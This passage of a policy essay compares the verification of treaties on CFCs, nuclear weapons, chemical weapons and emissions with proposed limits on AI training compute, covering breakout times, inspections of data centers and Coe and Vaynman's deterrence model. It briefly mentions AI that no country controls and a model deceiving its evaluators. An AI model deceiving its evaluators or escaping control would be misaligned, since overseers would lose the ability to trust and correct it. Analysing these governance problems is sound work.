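Scientists took more than five years to notice and report the secret CFC-11 emissions of the 2010s. Such a delay could be disastrous with nuclear weapons, but this one did limited damage to the ozone layer. Six years of extra emissions at 13,000 tons a year added 78,000 tons, about 1.4 percent of the CFC-11 already in the air. The total in the air had previously been falling by roughly 50,000 tons a year, so the extra gas set its decline back by about a year and a half. More CFC-11 will leak from foam made with the secret supply.

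CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the air on average, so the share of any release that remains after *t* years is

*e*^(−*t*/50)

Of the CFC-11 released in a given year, 82 percent is still in the atmosphere after ten years and 37 percent after fifty. Governments that discover a violation late can stop further emissions but must wait decades for the earlier ones to disappear, so the damage depends on how much gas builds up before then. In 2019, Sandip Dhomse and colleagues used an atmospheric model to estimate that ten years of secret production for foam would delay the disappearance of the Antarctic ozone hole by a few years. If CFC-11 emissions instead stayed at 67,000 tons a year, they estimated a delay of well over a decade. The treaty can therefore withstand a detection delay of several years, but not several decades.

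The violators also gained little. If CFC-11 saved foam makers $1,000 a ton, using 50,000 tons a year would save them $50 million, which matters to a small factory but gives China no power over its rivals. CFC-11 production also has no point, like the completion of a bomb, after which detection is useless.

The same is true of carbon dioxide. The IPCC estimates that every trillion tons warms the planet by about 0.45°C. A country that hid 100 million tons a year for ten years would add a billion tons, which would warm the planet by about 0.00045°C. At a carbon price of $50 a ton, it would avoid paying $5 billion a year, but other countries would have time to find the hidden emissions and respond with trade measures.

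Many small violations could still add up. If every country hid 5 percent of its emissions, the world would emit about 2 billion tons a year more than it reported, enough to add almost 0.01°C in a decade. The political damage might be greater, because governments may stop making costly cuts if they believe others are cheating. Even so, inspectors do not have to catch a violation within weeks to prevent most of the harm.

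### Training time as breakout time

As with uranium enrichment, the work of training an AI model accumulates at a rate set by the number of machines. The table shows how long H100s at 40 percent utilization take to reach three of the proposed limits.

| Number of H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
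| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

These times cover only the main training run. A developer also needs to prepare data, run experiments and often train the model further afterwards, so a violator starting from nothing would take longer, though one that had already done the preparation legally might not.

A legal model can also provide a head start, much like a stock of enriched uranium. Suppose an agreement bans models above 10^25 FLOP, and a developer has an approved one trained with 9 × 10^24. With 10,000 H100s, the developer could bring that model to the limit in three days, while training a new one to the same point would take a month. This head start is a reason to keep track of approved models close to the limit, although the comparison with uranium is imperfect because nothing special happens to a model at exactly 10^25 FLOP.

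At a declared site, detection could be fast enough. Kimpson's power sensor typically detected hidden training within three seconds in the laboratory. Governments would still have to confirm the alarm and stop the run. The test-ban treaty, which is not in force, would give inspectors up to six days to reach the country after a request. In that time, 10,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the alarm came at the start of the run, inspectors on that timetable would arrive too late to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but more than three weeks before the run reached 10^25. To enforce the lower limit, inspectors would have to be at the site already, or the chips would have to shut down automatically.

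A hidden site with 100 chips would need most of a year to reach 10^24 FLOP, but inspectors may never find it. Satellites may reveal a site with 100,000 chips more than a year before it opens. Once running, that site could pass 10^24 FLOP in an afternoon.

A government could also expel the inspectors and train openly. Huawei's Horinger campus, with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, could reach 10^25 FLOP in less than four days but would need about a year for 10^27. Like the Iran deal's cap on centrifuges, a cap on the speed of each cluster guarantees a minimum breakout time, as long as the violator cannot quickly link several clusters together.

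### After the model has been copied

Late discovery is a bigger problem with AI than with uranium. A state that has enriched enough uranium for a bomb still has to build the weapon, and until then other governments can try to seize or destroy the material. A developer can use a finished model the same day and copy it within seconds. Daley therefore argues that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning." He wants chips to report on training while it is under way, and he wants a fast procedure for challenging suspicious runs.

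Other governments could still try to cut off the violator's supply of chips or demand inspections of its largest data centers, because a large model needs many chips to serve millions of users or run thousands of copies at once. Daley suggests escalating penalties, such as stricter inspections and then a loss of access to the other side's market. These penalties might deter the next violation, but they would not take the model away from the violator. How strong a response would have to be is largely an open question, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

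### How much a short lead is worth

If a model gives its owner only a brief commercial advantage, governments could accept finding out about it a few months late. Researchers disagree about whether the advantage would be that limited.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, describes how a short lead could become decisive as AI systems take over more and more of the research that produces their successors. If they made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace, and the leader might use those gains to move even faster. This depends on whether research could continue at that pace with a limited number of chips for experiments.

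Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower effects. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that companies and governments take years or decades to reorganize around a new technology, even if it improves quickly. On that view, an army that got a better model three months early would still have to test it, build it into its equipment and train people to use it.

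The early nuclear age gives some support to the second view. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not turn that lead into a lasting monopoly. But it had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and each additional one needed scarce material. By contrast, a government with a more capable model could copy it as many times as its chips allowed.

Scher and colleagues worry more about AI that no country can control than about which country leads. If they are right, such an AI would be a disaster for every country, including the violator, and detecting the violation after training could be too late. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat, but one that thought the danger was exaggerated might still try.

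These beliefs also affect whether states would accept monitoring. Daley thinks limited monitoring is plausible when both sides expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last. A government that believes its lead could become permanent has a reason to refuse, because early warning would help its rival catch up.

Falling training costs have so far helped rivals catch up. But people did most of the research in those years, so that record does not show what would happen if AI systems did it. A government that expects leads to stay short could accept monthly checks under a limit of 10^25 FLOP. One that fears that one side's lead will keep growing would want an alarm within hours and the power to stop the chips at once.

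## Gaining access against claims of sovereignty and commercial secrecy

Raising an alarm within hours requires sensors or inspectors at the site, and the government that controls the site has to allow them. Governments have usually refused at first, and companies have worried about their trade secrets. Many later agreed, often after negotiators had limited how often inspectors could visit or how much they could learn.

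### Soviet refusals

The Soviet Union did not always oppose inspections. *Verification*, a history by two Soviet diplomats (Kokeyev and Androsov, 1990), recounts that in March 1928 Moscow proposed international inspections of suspected violators. Western governments rejected the plan. Washington had already told its negotiators that the United States would not tolerate inspection by foreigners.

Nuclear weapons reversed these positions. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work and search every country for secret plants. The United States would give up its bombs only once this system was running. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. It wanted a ban first and inspections afterwards. Kokeyev and Androsov acknowledge that Soviet negotiators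 also wanted terms that would let their country catch up in atomic research if the United States refused a ban.

In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange military information and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Bohlen's (1955) *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* describes Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's reaction that evening as "100 percent negative." Khrushchev said the flights would only help intelligence services confirm what they partly knew, while leaving both sides' weapons in place. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* called the idea "spying," according to *Time*.

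The objection had a military basis. Kokeyev and Androsov explain that photographs of Soviet bases would have helped the United States aim a first strike, when it had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. The same photographs would have reassured Washington about a Soviet surprise attack. Soviet negotiators also called compulsory inspections espionage in the test-ban talks, where the two sides later argued over whether to allow three or seven visits a year.

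But in 1959 Moscow accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that Soviet refusals depended on what inspectors might see, not simply on principle or habit.

Russia eventually accepted a version of Open Skies in a treaty signed in 1992. Each country had a quota of flights, the cameras could not distinguish objects smaller than about 30 centimeters, and the host could insist on supplying the aircraft. By then the largest powers had satellites with sharper cameras, so the flights revealed little new to them. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

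### The reversal in Stockholm

The Soviet Union first agreed to inspections on its own territory for troop exercises. In 1986, 35 countries were negotiating in Stockholm over how to make such exercises less alarming to neighboring countries. Coe and Vaynman describe an August meeting of the Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body. Oleg Grinevsky, a Soviet negotiator, argued that inspections would also let Moscow learn about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the general staff, objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were.

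The politicians overruled Akhromeyev. At the end of the month they sent him to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspectors, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*.

A quota made the offer easier to accept. No country had to allow more than three inspections a year, or more than one by the same country, but it could not refuse an inspection within that limit. "Until the quota has been used up, we would have to accept them," Grinevsky said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks*. A team of up to four people had 48 hours for its inspection, and the host could keep it away from military bases and other sensitive places.

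The two sides still disagreed about whose aircraft would carry the inspectors. Moscow insisted on using the host country's aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986), while Western governments feared that a host might supply defective planes to obstruct an inspection. The final agreement left the choice of aircraft to the two countries involved and let an inspector watch the navigation instruments.

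### The INF Treaty and American second thoughts

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Many of them traveled on trucks, which satellites could easily miss, so in the early 1980s the United States had demanded inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union had refused.

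Coe and Vaynman report that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would have considered unsafe at home, because they expected the Soviets to refuse and take the blame. By 1987 the Soviets were no longer refusing, and one of their negotiators even proposed letting inspectors inside missile factories when the Americans had asked only to stand at the gates.

US officials now had to consider what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. Critics called the original demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have opened even a breakfast cereal factory to inspection. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether.

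The final terms, set out in the *INF Treaty Text* (1987) and its inspection protocol, gave both sides the same rights:

| Inspection | What inspectors could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| First count | Check declared numbers at bases and support sites during the first 90 days | No missile factories |
| Short-notice visits | Check declared or former sites: 20 visits a year for three years, then 15 for five years and 10 for five | Ten inspectors; 24 hours, or 32 if the host agreed; only the host took photographs |
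| Destruction | Watch the other side destroy its missiles and launchers | 20 inspectors |
| Permanent post | Watch the exits of one missile plant for up to 13 years | 30 inspectors, who could not enter the plant |

Each side could therefore make 185 short-notice visits over 13 years. Once a team had landed and named a site, the host had nine hours to take the inspectors there. But they could choose only from an agreed list, so they had no right to visit a suspicious building elsewhere. Both governments knew that some missiles might stay hidden. The treaty also banned flight tests, which satellites and radar could detect, so hidden missiles would have become less reliable with age.

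The Votkinsk factory was a harder problem because it still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-25's first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20, and the two left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history of the inspections, the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long and the SS-25's was 3.07. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner, CargoScan, to show this 20-centimeter difference without revealing the rest of the missile. Up to eight times a year, inspectors could also have a canister opened and look inside.

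Even this narrow measurement caused a crisis in late February 1990, when Soviet officials objected to the procedures for using CargoScan, including how the Americans stored its data on magnetic tape. A railcar that left the plant on March 1 waited in the American compound for more than a week. It and two others then left unscanned, although inspectors had measured them by hand. The American secretary of state protested, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. By the end of March they had agreed on new procedures and the scanner was working.

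Soviet inspectors posted at Magna, Utah, had less to check because the plant there had stopped making rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile in June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect. They measured any cargo large enough to be a banned missile stage. The United States opened the plant for reciprocity, so the Soviet government could tell its military that the Americans had accepted foreign monitors too.

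Coe and Vaynman, who also model the transparency–security trade-off formally, argue that the INF Treaty became possible once both sides saw that inspectors could do their job without learning too much. CargoScan supports this explanation, but Moscow had accepted inspectors in Stockholm a year earlier without such a device. Politics also mattered, because the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, wanted agreements with the West and overrode their generals. Shevardnadze later wrote that the secrecy had mainly served to "hide our weaknesses and inadequacies." He had won the argument and had reason to belittle his opponents' fears, but Akhromeyev's own objection in the Politburo supports his claim.

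Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, it had no right under the treaty to inspect. The treaty lapsed in August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

### Protecting chemical companies

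The Montreal Protocol avoided most of these disputes by relying on reported figures instead of site visits. But production figures can also be valuable to a competitor, especially in a country with only two CFC makers. In 1989 the parties agreed that a government could ask the secretariat to keep its figures confidential, in which case the secretariat would publish them only as part of larger totals. Another government could see the original figures if it promised in writing not to disclose them.

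The treaty weights each chemical by how much it damages ozone, which also hides some details. If a country reports 46,000 weighted tons of CFC production, a competitor cannot tell whether it made 46,000 tons of CFC-11, or 30,000 tons of CFC-11 and 20,000 tons of CFC-113, which counts 0.8 times as much per ton. The secretariat can still check the total against the limit. Confidentiality hinders outside scientists more, because they cannot compare a confidential figure with the emissions they measure near that country.

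Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors enter factories. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty organization's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

The United States had proposed very open inspections in 1984, again despite doubts within its own government. Coe and Vaynman cite a CIA memorandum from that year in which the office of the defense secretary supported "unimpeded" access to all government facilities. The intelligence agencies, the military chiefs and the State Department objected to proposing terms the United States could not itself accept. The Soviet Union agreed to compulsory challenge inspections in 1987, and by 1991 the United States was asking for limits on them. Meanwhile, British officials had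 held practice inspections at their own military sites and found that a host could protect most secrets while showing that it had no chemical weapons.

The solution was managed access, which lets inspectors enter but allows the host to remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers first. The host can limit chemical analysis to whether particular banned chemicals or their traces are present, so that inspectors do not learn a company's recipes. It can also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of searching them all. If the host keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that nothing illegal is there.

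The host can also delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country, so five days may pass between the 12-hour notice and their entry. Many chemicals leave traces that survive a hurried cleaning, so this delay does less damage than it would if the inspectors were looking for computer files.

Nobody knows how well these rules would work in a real dispute, because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that the United States concluded in 2024 that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the convention's inspectors did not open an official investigation. An accuser risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand to inspect its own sites in return. A 1998 US law also weakens the right to inspect by letting the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national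 security and forbidding inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, to check the reactor fuel Iraq had declared. They did not enter nearby buildings where Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. Iraq still resisted, and in June 1991 its soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment.

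No undefeated government would have accepted such powers. The IAEA instead drafted the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to add to its existing agreement with the agency. The agency's board approved it in 1997, and more than 140 states have brought it into force.

A state that joins has to report much more, including its uranium mines, its production of centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit other buildings at a nuclear site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and analyze the dust. A few particles can reveal that someone has enriched uranium.

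In return, the protocol restricts how inspectors use these rights. They may not routinely check every statement in a declaration, and they generally need a specific reason to visit places other than declared nuclear sites. States can also arrange managed access to protect commercial secrets, or designs that would help others build a bomb, as long as inspectors can still do their work.

This kind of protection can limit what inspectors learn. In 2004 Brazil, which had refused to sign the protocol, put screens around the centrifuges at its new Resende plant, saying it was guarding its own design. After months of argument, the IAEA agreed to inspect the pipes and valves and measure the uranium going in and out, without seeing the centrifuges. These checks can show whether uranium is missing, but they reveal less about how fast the plant could enrich it, which an outsider would need to know to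 estimate a breakout time.

### The Copenhagen dispute

Heads of government argued over access to emissions data at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009. The United States wanted foreign experts to check whether China was carrying out its promised climate measures. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton offered to help raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020 if all major economies made their actions transparent. President Obama said that an agreement without such checks would be a hollow victory.

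China accepted foreign review of projects that foreigners paid for, but argued that outside checks on measures it funded itself would violate its sovereignty. Foreign reviewers would mostly have seen statistics, which were unlikely to expose military secrets but might have embarrassed the government. A finding that China had missed its goals could also have supported demands for binding limits.

Obama settled the wording with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Developing countries would check their own measures and report the results every two years. Other governments could then hold "international consultations and analysis" that respected national sovereignty. The next year, the Cancún conference added that this process would be non-intrusive and non-punitive, and that experts would not discuss whether a country's policies were appropriate.

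The Paris Agreement kept those assurances and extended them to every country. China accepted closer review partly because the United States would face the same process. But the assurances weakened verification much more than the protections in the INF Treaty did. Under that treaty, CargoScan showed whether a missile was banned while hiding most of it. Paris reviewers can point out a doubtful figure but cannot replace it.

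### AI laboratories and data centers

An AI data center contains more secrets than most factories. A visitor with full access might see a company's training data and code, or the work of its military customers. The layout of the power and cooling systems would help someone plan sabotage. A visitor could also steal the product itself by copying a model's weights, a risk that did not exist when inspectors examined missiles.

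Methods are even easier to carry away, because an engineer can remember them. If an inspector learned a trick that halved the computation for a training run, a rival who heard about it would need only 5,000 chips for work that had taken 10,000. The INF protocol forbade inspectors to disclose what they had learned, even after leaving the job. That rule would be hard to enforce in AI, where engineers often change employers and a former inspector would be an attractive hire for a competitor. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

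Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading American and Chinese companies probably already know the industry's general technical figures, so publishing them would hardly change the balance between the two countries. This is plausible for industry-wide trends in computing and data, but the argument is weaker for opening the records of a particular training run, which a verifier would need in order to check compliance with a limit.

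Managed access would have to work differently at a data center than at a chemical plant. Logging off the computers would hide the activity that inspectors came to check. Random selection would transfer more easily, since inspectors could examine randomly chosen racks of chips or segments of training. The jointly guarded computers that Baker and colleagues proposed for re-running training are meant to restrict the result to a yes or no, as in chemical analysis.

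Equal inspection quotas could also favor the United States, which has received about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China since 2022. If each side could visit the same number of similar sites, American inspectors would see a larger share of China's capacity than Chinese inspectors would see of America's. China might ask for a quota based on computing power, but the United States might object to opening more sites than it could visit.

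Neither the United States nor China has publicly agreed to let the other inspect its data centers. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi discussed talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced the talks as a formal result while the United States at first issued no matching statement, and warns that disputes over access and verification could disrupt them. In September the two governments agreed to open a dialogue, and the United States proposed that they notify each other of certain AI incidents, which would not require either side to admit inspectors.

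That same month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories. The evaluators would have the same access as employees while a model was still in training, and could test whether it had reached agreed danger thresholds. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. This access is easier for the companies to accept because they would be admitting an outside organization instead of a competitor or a foreign government.

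It also makes the evaluators less useful for a treaty. China would have to trust evaluators admitted by an American company and would have none of its own there. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Amodei had paired his proposal with measures to preserve the American lead, including a ban on chip sales to China. On September 14 Reuters asked China's Foreign Ministry about the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead. A spokesman replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Zhao reads this as a response to Amodei's framing, not as a position on evaluators.

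Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public, and some companies must pass a security assessment before launch. A company that releases only a model's weights may not count as providing a public service. A newer Chinese safety framework asks developers to check safety during training and lists the risk that a model might deceive its evaluators, but it is only guidance. Zhao notes that no current Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing presence inside a laboratory.

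American and Chinese researchers have begun to look for terms that each side could accept. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 24, 2026) discusses verification through oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure, and recommends that the two countries develop the tools in ways both can trust. CargoScan is a precedent. American engineers built it, but they had to explain it to Soviet experts and change the procedures before Moscow would let them use it.

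## Judging which agreements observability made possible

The inspectors at Votkinsk had to learn enough to recognize a banned missile, but not so much that Moscow would have felt safer without the treaty. Coe and Vaynman modeled this problem mathematically to explain why states so rarely agree to limit arms.

### Deals without inspections

The model has two states. One can try to build a weapon in secret. The other watches for this and can respond with sanctions, a build-up of its own or war. Time passes in short periods, and in each one the first state decides whether to pay for an attempt. A deal that relies only on the watching state's own satellites and spies can hold if

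*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

- *λ* is the chance that an attempt produces the weapon within one period, and *k* is what the attempt costs.
- *τ* is the chance per period that the watching state detects an attempt.
- *G* is what the weapon would be worth to the first state, compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed.
- *S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war.
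- *δ* is how much a payoff in the next period counts compared with the same payoff now.

The left side is what the first state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. The watching state can offer up to *S* as a reward for compliance. The first state loses that reward if the watching state detects the attempt to cheat, or if the attempt succeeds and the weapon becomes known.

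Suppose *δ* = 0.9, *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 2, *k* = 0.05 and *G* = 5. Then

0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9*τ*) × 2 ≥ 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.05

0.18 + 1.62*τ* ≥ 0.40, so *τ* ≥ 0.136

The deal can hold if the monitoring state has about a 14 percent chance per period of catching a cheat. A state that kept trying would get the weapon before being caught about 45 percent of the time, but it would lose the benefits of the deal either way. In the next table, one number changes at a time.

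| Change to the example | Chance of detection needed per period |
|---|---|
| No change | 14% |
| The weapon is worth 2 instead of 5 | 0% |
| The weapon is worth 8 | 30% |
| Each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success | 34% |
| The deal saves 1 instead of 2 | 38% |

When cheating gains little, as with secret CFC production, a deal can survive without any monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman assume that a state that cheats successfully will reveal the new weapon at once to gain bargaining power. This makes sense for a bomb, but the owner of a forbidden AI model might prefer to use it quietly. If successful cheating stayed secret, the required chance of detection in the example would rise from 14 to about 25 percent. Their model also leaves out false alarms, which make deals harder to sustain because an innocent state may be punished.

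### When inspections help

Inspections raise the chance of detection. If inspectors learned nothing except whether the state was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In practice they may also learn where a state's defenses are weak, which makes it more attractive for the other side to attack or to build up its own forces. The deal is safe from this only if

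1 + *δA* − *k* + *δ*[*λW* + (1 − *λ*)*V*] ≤ 1 / (1 − *δ*)

Here *A* is what the watching state would get by turning on a state it has inspected. *W* is what the inspected state would get with the weapon, and *V* is what it would get if it left the deal and failed to build one. The left side adds up what the two states could get by breaking the deal, including 1 for the current period. The right side is everything they have to share, which is 10 when *δ* is 0.9. With *W* = 8 and *V* = 3, the condition becomes 4.1 + 0.9*A* ≤ 10, so *A* can be at most 6.56.

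Suppose that *A* is 5 without inspections and that satellites catch 5 percent of attempts. Inspectors then have to add 9 percentage points to reach 14 percent. If each point raises *A* by 0.05, *A* reaches only 5.45 and the deal is safe. If each point raises *A* by 0.2, *A* passes 6.56 before inspectors have added 8 points. No level of inspection then works, because any that would catch enough cheating would also reveal too much. (The example keeps the 14 percent fixed, though in the full model it can rise as inspectors learn more.)

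### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had good reason to cheat, and American intelligence had repeatedly missed its weapons programs. Only very intrusive inspections could have reassured American officials. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. The visits Iraq obstructed were mostly to Saddam's palaces and to the office that both hid weapons programs and protected him. Iraq had suspended those programs by 1996, but the United States took the obstruction as evidence that they continued, and invaded in 2003.

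Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military vehicles and aircraft. Inspectors had managed to monitor these in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to accept inspectors at home. The British feared that France would see how few weapons they had and stop believing their promise to protect it.

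Coe and Vaynman compare failed Cold War talks with later ones that succeeded. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but SALT produced an agreement in 1972, after satellites had improved. The INF talks succeeded once negotiators replaced "anytime, anywhere" inspections with narrower ones.

Private records give the theory its best support. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspectors posed to the regime, with no foreign audience to impress. Public complaints about spying are weaker evidence, since a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always claim that inspections would expose its secrets. Coe and Vaynman also chose the three periods themselves. These periods account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but fear of inspections did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

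### Distinguishability and integration

In 2023 Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, asked which technologies make the trade-off worse. Daley draws on their answer, which depends on two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily others can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Verifiers need to see more when it is low. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. High integration makes inspectors more likely to learn things unrelated to the agreement.

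Vaynman and Volpe graded 24 weapon technologies. Some changed over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few technical obstacles | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft: many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology: some agreements, several with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

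The group with almost no agreements is called the "dead zone." Satellites entered it in the 1970s, when human spaceflight programs began to focus on space stations and on craft that could maneuver close to other objects in orbit. A craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it, and by then both armed forces and businesses relied on satellites. American and Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, while the United States feared what inspectors might learn about its other spacecraft.

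Vaynman and Volpe also explain SALT differently. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger, so analysts could tell them apart more easily. On this account, both better satellites and changes in the rockets helped make SALT possible.

The overall pattern is clear, but only seven cases fall in the best and worst groups. Vaynman and Volpe also had to grade each technology by judgment, and they could know whether an agreement had followed.

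Their cases cover only weapons. The next table shows where they placed nuclear technology, missiles and military AI, and applies the same scheme to the other regulated objects.

| Object | Is forbidden activity easy to distinguish? | How widely is it used? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium production | No, the same plants can serve reactors and bombs | Narrowly | Vaynman and Volpe |
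| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | Narrowly | Vaynman and Volpe |
| Nuclear tests | Yes, except very small ones | Narrowly | Extension |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | No, legal feedstock can be the same chemical | Widely in industry | Extension |
| Greenhouse gases | No, a ton above the limit is the same as one below it | Almost everywhere | Extension |
| Military AI | No | Increasingly widely | Vaynman and Volpe |
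| AI training above a compute limit | Yes, if the limit covers all training and inspectors can measure it | Increasingly widely | Extension |

States accepted binding limits on greenhouse gases in 1997, even though the gases would belong in the dead zone. Emissions statistics seldom expose military secrets, so widespread emissions hinder agreement less than widespread use of a weapon would.

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail because inspectors would need access to software that also supports other weapons and products. A compute limit avoids part of this problem because it applies to every training run, whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to tell military trucks from civilian ones. That ban would have eliminated civilian trucks too, and a compute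 limit could likewise rule out a useful medical model. Inspectors enforcing a compute limit would still have to enter data centers full of unrelated secrets.

### The case for politics

Better monitoring does not appear to be enough to produce or sustain arms control agreements. Monitoring equipment is far better now than in the Cold War, but the United States and Russia have let their main agreements lapse. New START expired without a replacement, even though both sides had used its inspection procedures for years. The network for monitoring the nuclear test ban works, but the treaty is not in force. In 2002, when relations were good, the two governments signed the Moscow Treaty without defining the warheads it limited.

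Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley summarizes, argues that instruments only narrow the range of possible risks, and that politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. An opponent can reject almost any treaty by pointing to a way of cheating that its verification might miss. Daley expects the same in AI, where some demands for better verification would expose real flaws and others would be attempts to kill the agreement.

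The British-American strategist Colin Gray went further in his 1992 book *House of Cards*, arguing that arms control must fail between hostile states, which need it most, and becomes possible only as their hostility fades. Keith Payne restates this argument in the foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026). Dodge adds that America's rivals ignore limits that become inconvenient, while the United States keeps to them. On this view, better sensors cannot help much because they do not change what a rival wants.

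Some agreements are hard to reconcile with Gray's claim. The 1963 test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the superpowers signed SALT during the Vietnam War. Gray's supporters can answer that these agreements limited little, since underground tests continued and warhead numbers kept growing. But if every agreement between enemies counts as unimportant, no evidence could disprove Gray's claim.

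Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) collects about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when a rival's domestic politics are in flux. States that trust each other can show restraint without a formal agreement, and states that expect cheating don't negotiate. A new leader or public unrest in the rival state makes both kinds of state less certain. Those that trusted their rival now want a formal agreement with light monitoring, while those that distrusted it may risk one with intensive monitoring.

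A simple example shows why uncertainty can help. Suppose restraint is worth 4 if the rival is honest. If the rival is dishonest, restraint brings a loss of 6 without monitoring but only 1 with it. Monitoring itself lowers the payoff by 1.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Value without monitoring | Value with monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.5 | Restraint without monitoring |
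| 50% | −1.0 | 0.5 | A monitored agreement |
| 90% | −5.0 | −1.5 | No agreement |

If monitoring cost 2 instead of 1, the agreement at 50 percent would fail too. Political change can create an opportunity for agreement, but states can use it only if they can afford the monitoring.

Vaynman applies this to the INF Treaty. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers were trying to work out how a scandal and an election defeat would affect Reagan's policies. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped the treaty, because they gave both sides a reason to try an agreement with strict inspections.

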